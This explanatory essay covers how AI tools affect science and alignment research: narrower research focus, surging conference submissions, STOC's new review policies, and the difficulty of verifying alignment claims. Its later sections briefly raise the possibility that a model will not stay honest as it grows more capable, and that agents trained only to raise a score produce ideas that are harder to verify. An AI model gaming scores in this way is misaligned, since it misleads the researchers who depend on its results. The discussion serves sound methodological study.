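The largest study of AI use in science also points towards less variety. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It used a language model to map the papers so that those on similar topics were close together, and measured how widely samples of papers spread. Papers that used AI covered a range about 4.6 percent narrower than papers that did not. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, so each had a good reason to use it.

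The most likely explanation is that AI methods need a lot of data, so people who use them work where data is plentiful. Hao and colleagues also found that scientists engaged with each other 22 percent less in AI research. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes "lonely crowds", in which many papers build on the same popular work but make little reference to each other.

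This is only indirect evidence about alignment. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, not agents, and the study left out computer science and mathematics. It also compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, so part of the difference may come from which researchers chose to use AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the wider evidence on AI and scientific creativity mixed. Still, the explanation about data could easily apply to alignment, where agents do best on problems with a clear score. If researchers gave agents whatever they do best, the field could end up with a lot of work on measurable problems and little on the rest.

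### More papers than reviewers can read

Submissions to two major computer science conferences have risen as papers have become easier to write. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can do efficiently, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for people who don't understand the problems. Submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

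STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, each member's load would have risen from about 24 papers to about 50, although outside reviewers take on some of the work. Reviewing was unreliable even before agents. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the results implied a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

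For 2027 STOC is trying several new rules:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and all submissions are public.
- An author has to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, and STOC requires authors to disclose any substantial use.

Requiring a recorded talk moves some of the work of reading submissions back to the people who submit them. An agent can't present the talk, so every submission now takes some of a person's time, and someone who doesn't understand the paper will struggle to present it. All 1,665 recordings would last about 700 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

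Naming the authors could put newcomers with a new direction at a disadvantage. Chu and Evans argued that overloaded readers judge a paper by the famous work it resembles, and a famous name is an even quicker way to judge. An alignment funder could copy the talk but withhold names, for example by having applicants explain their idea to one reviewer while the others read an anonymous proposal.

### Claims that a computer can't check

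Mathematicians can reduce the work of checking a proof by writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. To trust the proof, a reader then only has to check that the theorem and its definitions are stated as intended. This works equally well whether a person or an agent wrote the proof. The reader still has to decide whether the theorem is worth knowing, which is why STOC has a problem even in a field full of proofs.

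Most alignment claims are harder to check. An agent can show that a training method made a model answer honestly on 10,000 test questions, but not that the model will be honest when it is more capable and the questions are about its own behaviour. Wen and colleagues could score their agents because people already knew the right answers and kept them hidden from the agents, but nobody will have such answers when people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

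More attempts make this worse. In a hypothetical case, agents try 1,000 directions, and 1 percent of them produce a method that works. A test passes every good method and 10 percent of the bad ones, so about 109 methods pass but only ten work. An expert who needs a week to examine each one would spend about two years on them. A test that passed only 1 percent of the bad methods would leave about 20 to examine, half of them good, and save more than a year and a half of the expert's time. Running another 1,000 attempts with the original test would instead add two years of work.

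Agents could do some of the checking too. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors considered serious, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper, though one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the rejections don't show that an AI reviewer could recognise a good one. One creator of the TASTE test wrote that training a model to judge one kind of hard-to-check research may not make it better at judging other kinds.

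Wen and colleagues are more optimistic for now. They say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent inventing them. But they expect the ideas to be harder to verify if agents train only to raise a score. They also point out that agents record every failed attempt by default, which human researchers seldom do. Such records could save others from repeating the same failures if they include how thoroughly each idea was tested, because a failure after five hours on a small data set should not discourage anyone from trying the idea again.
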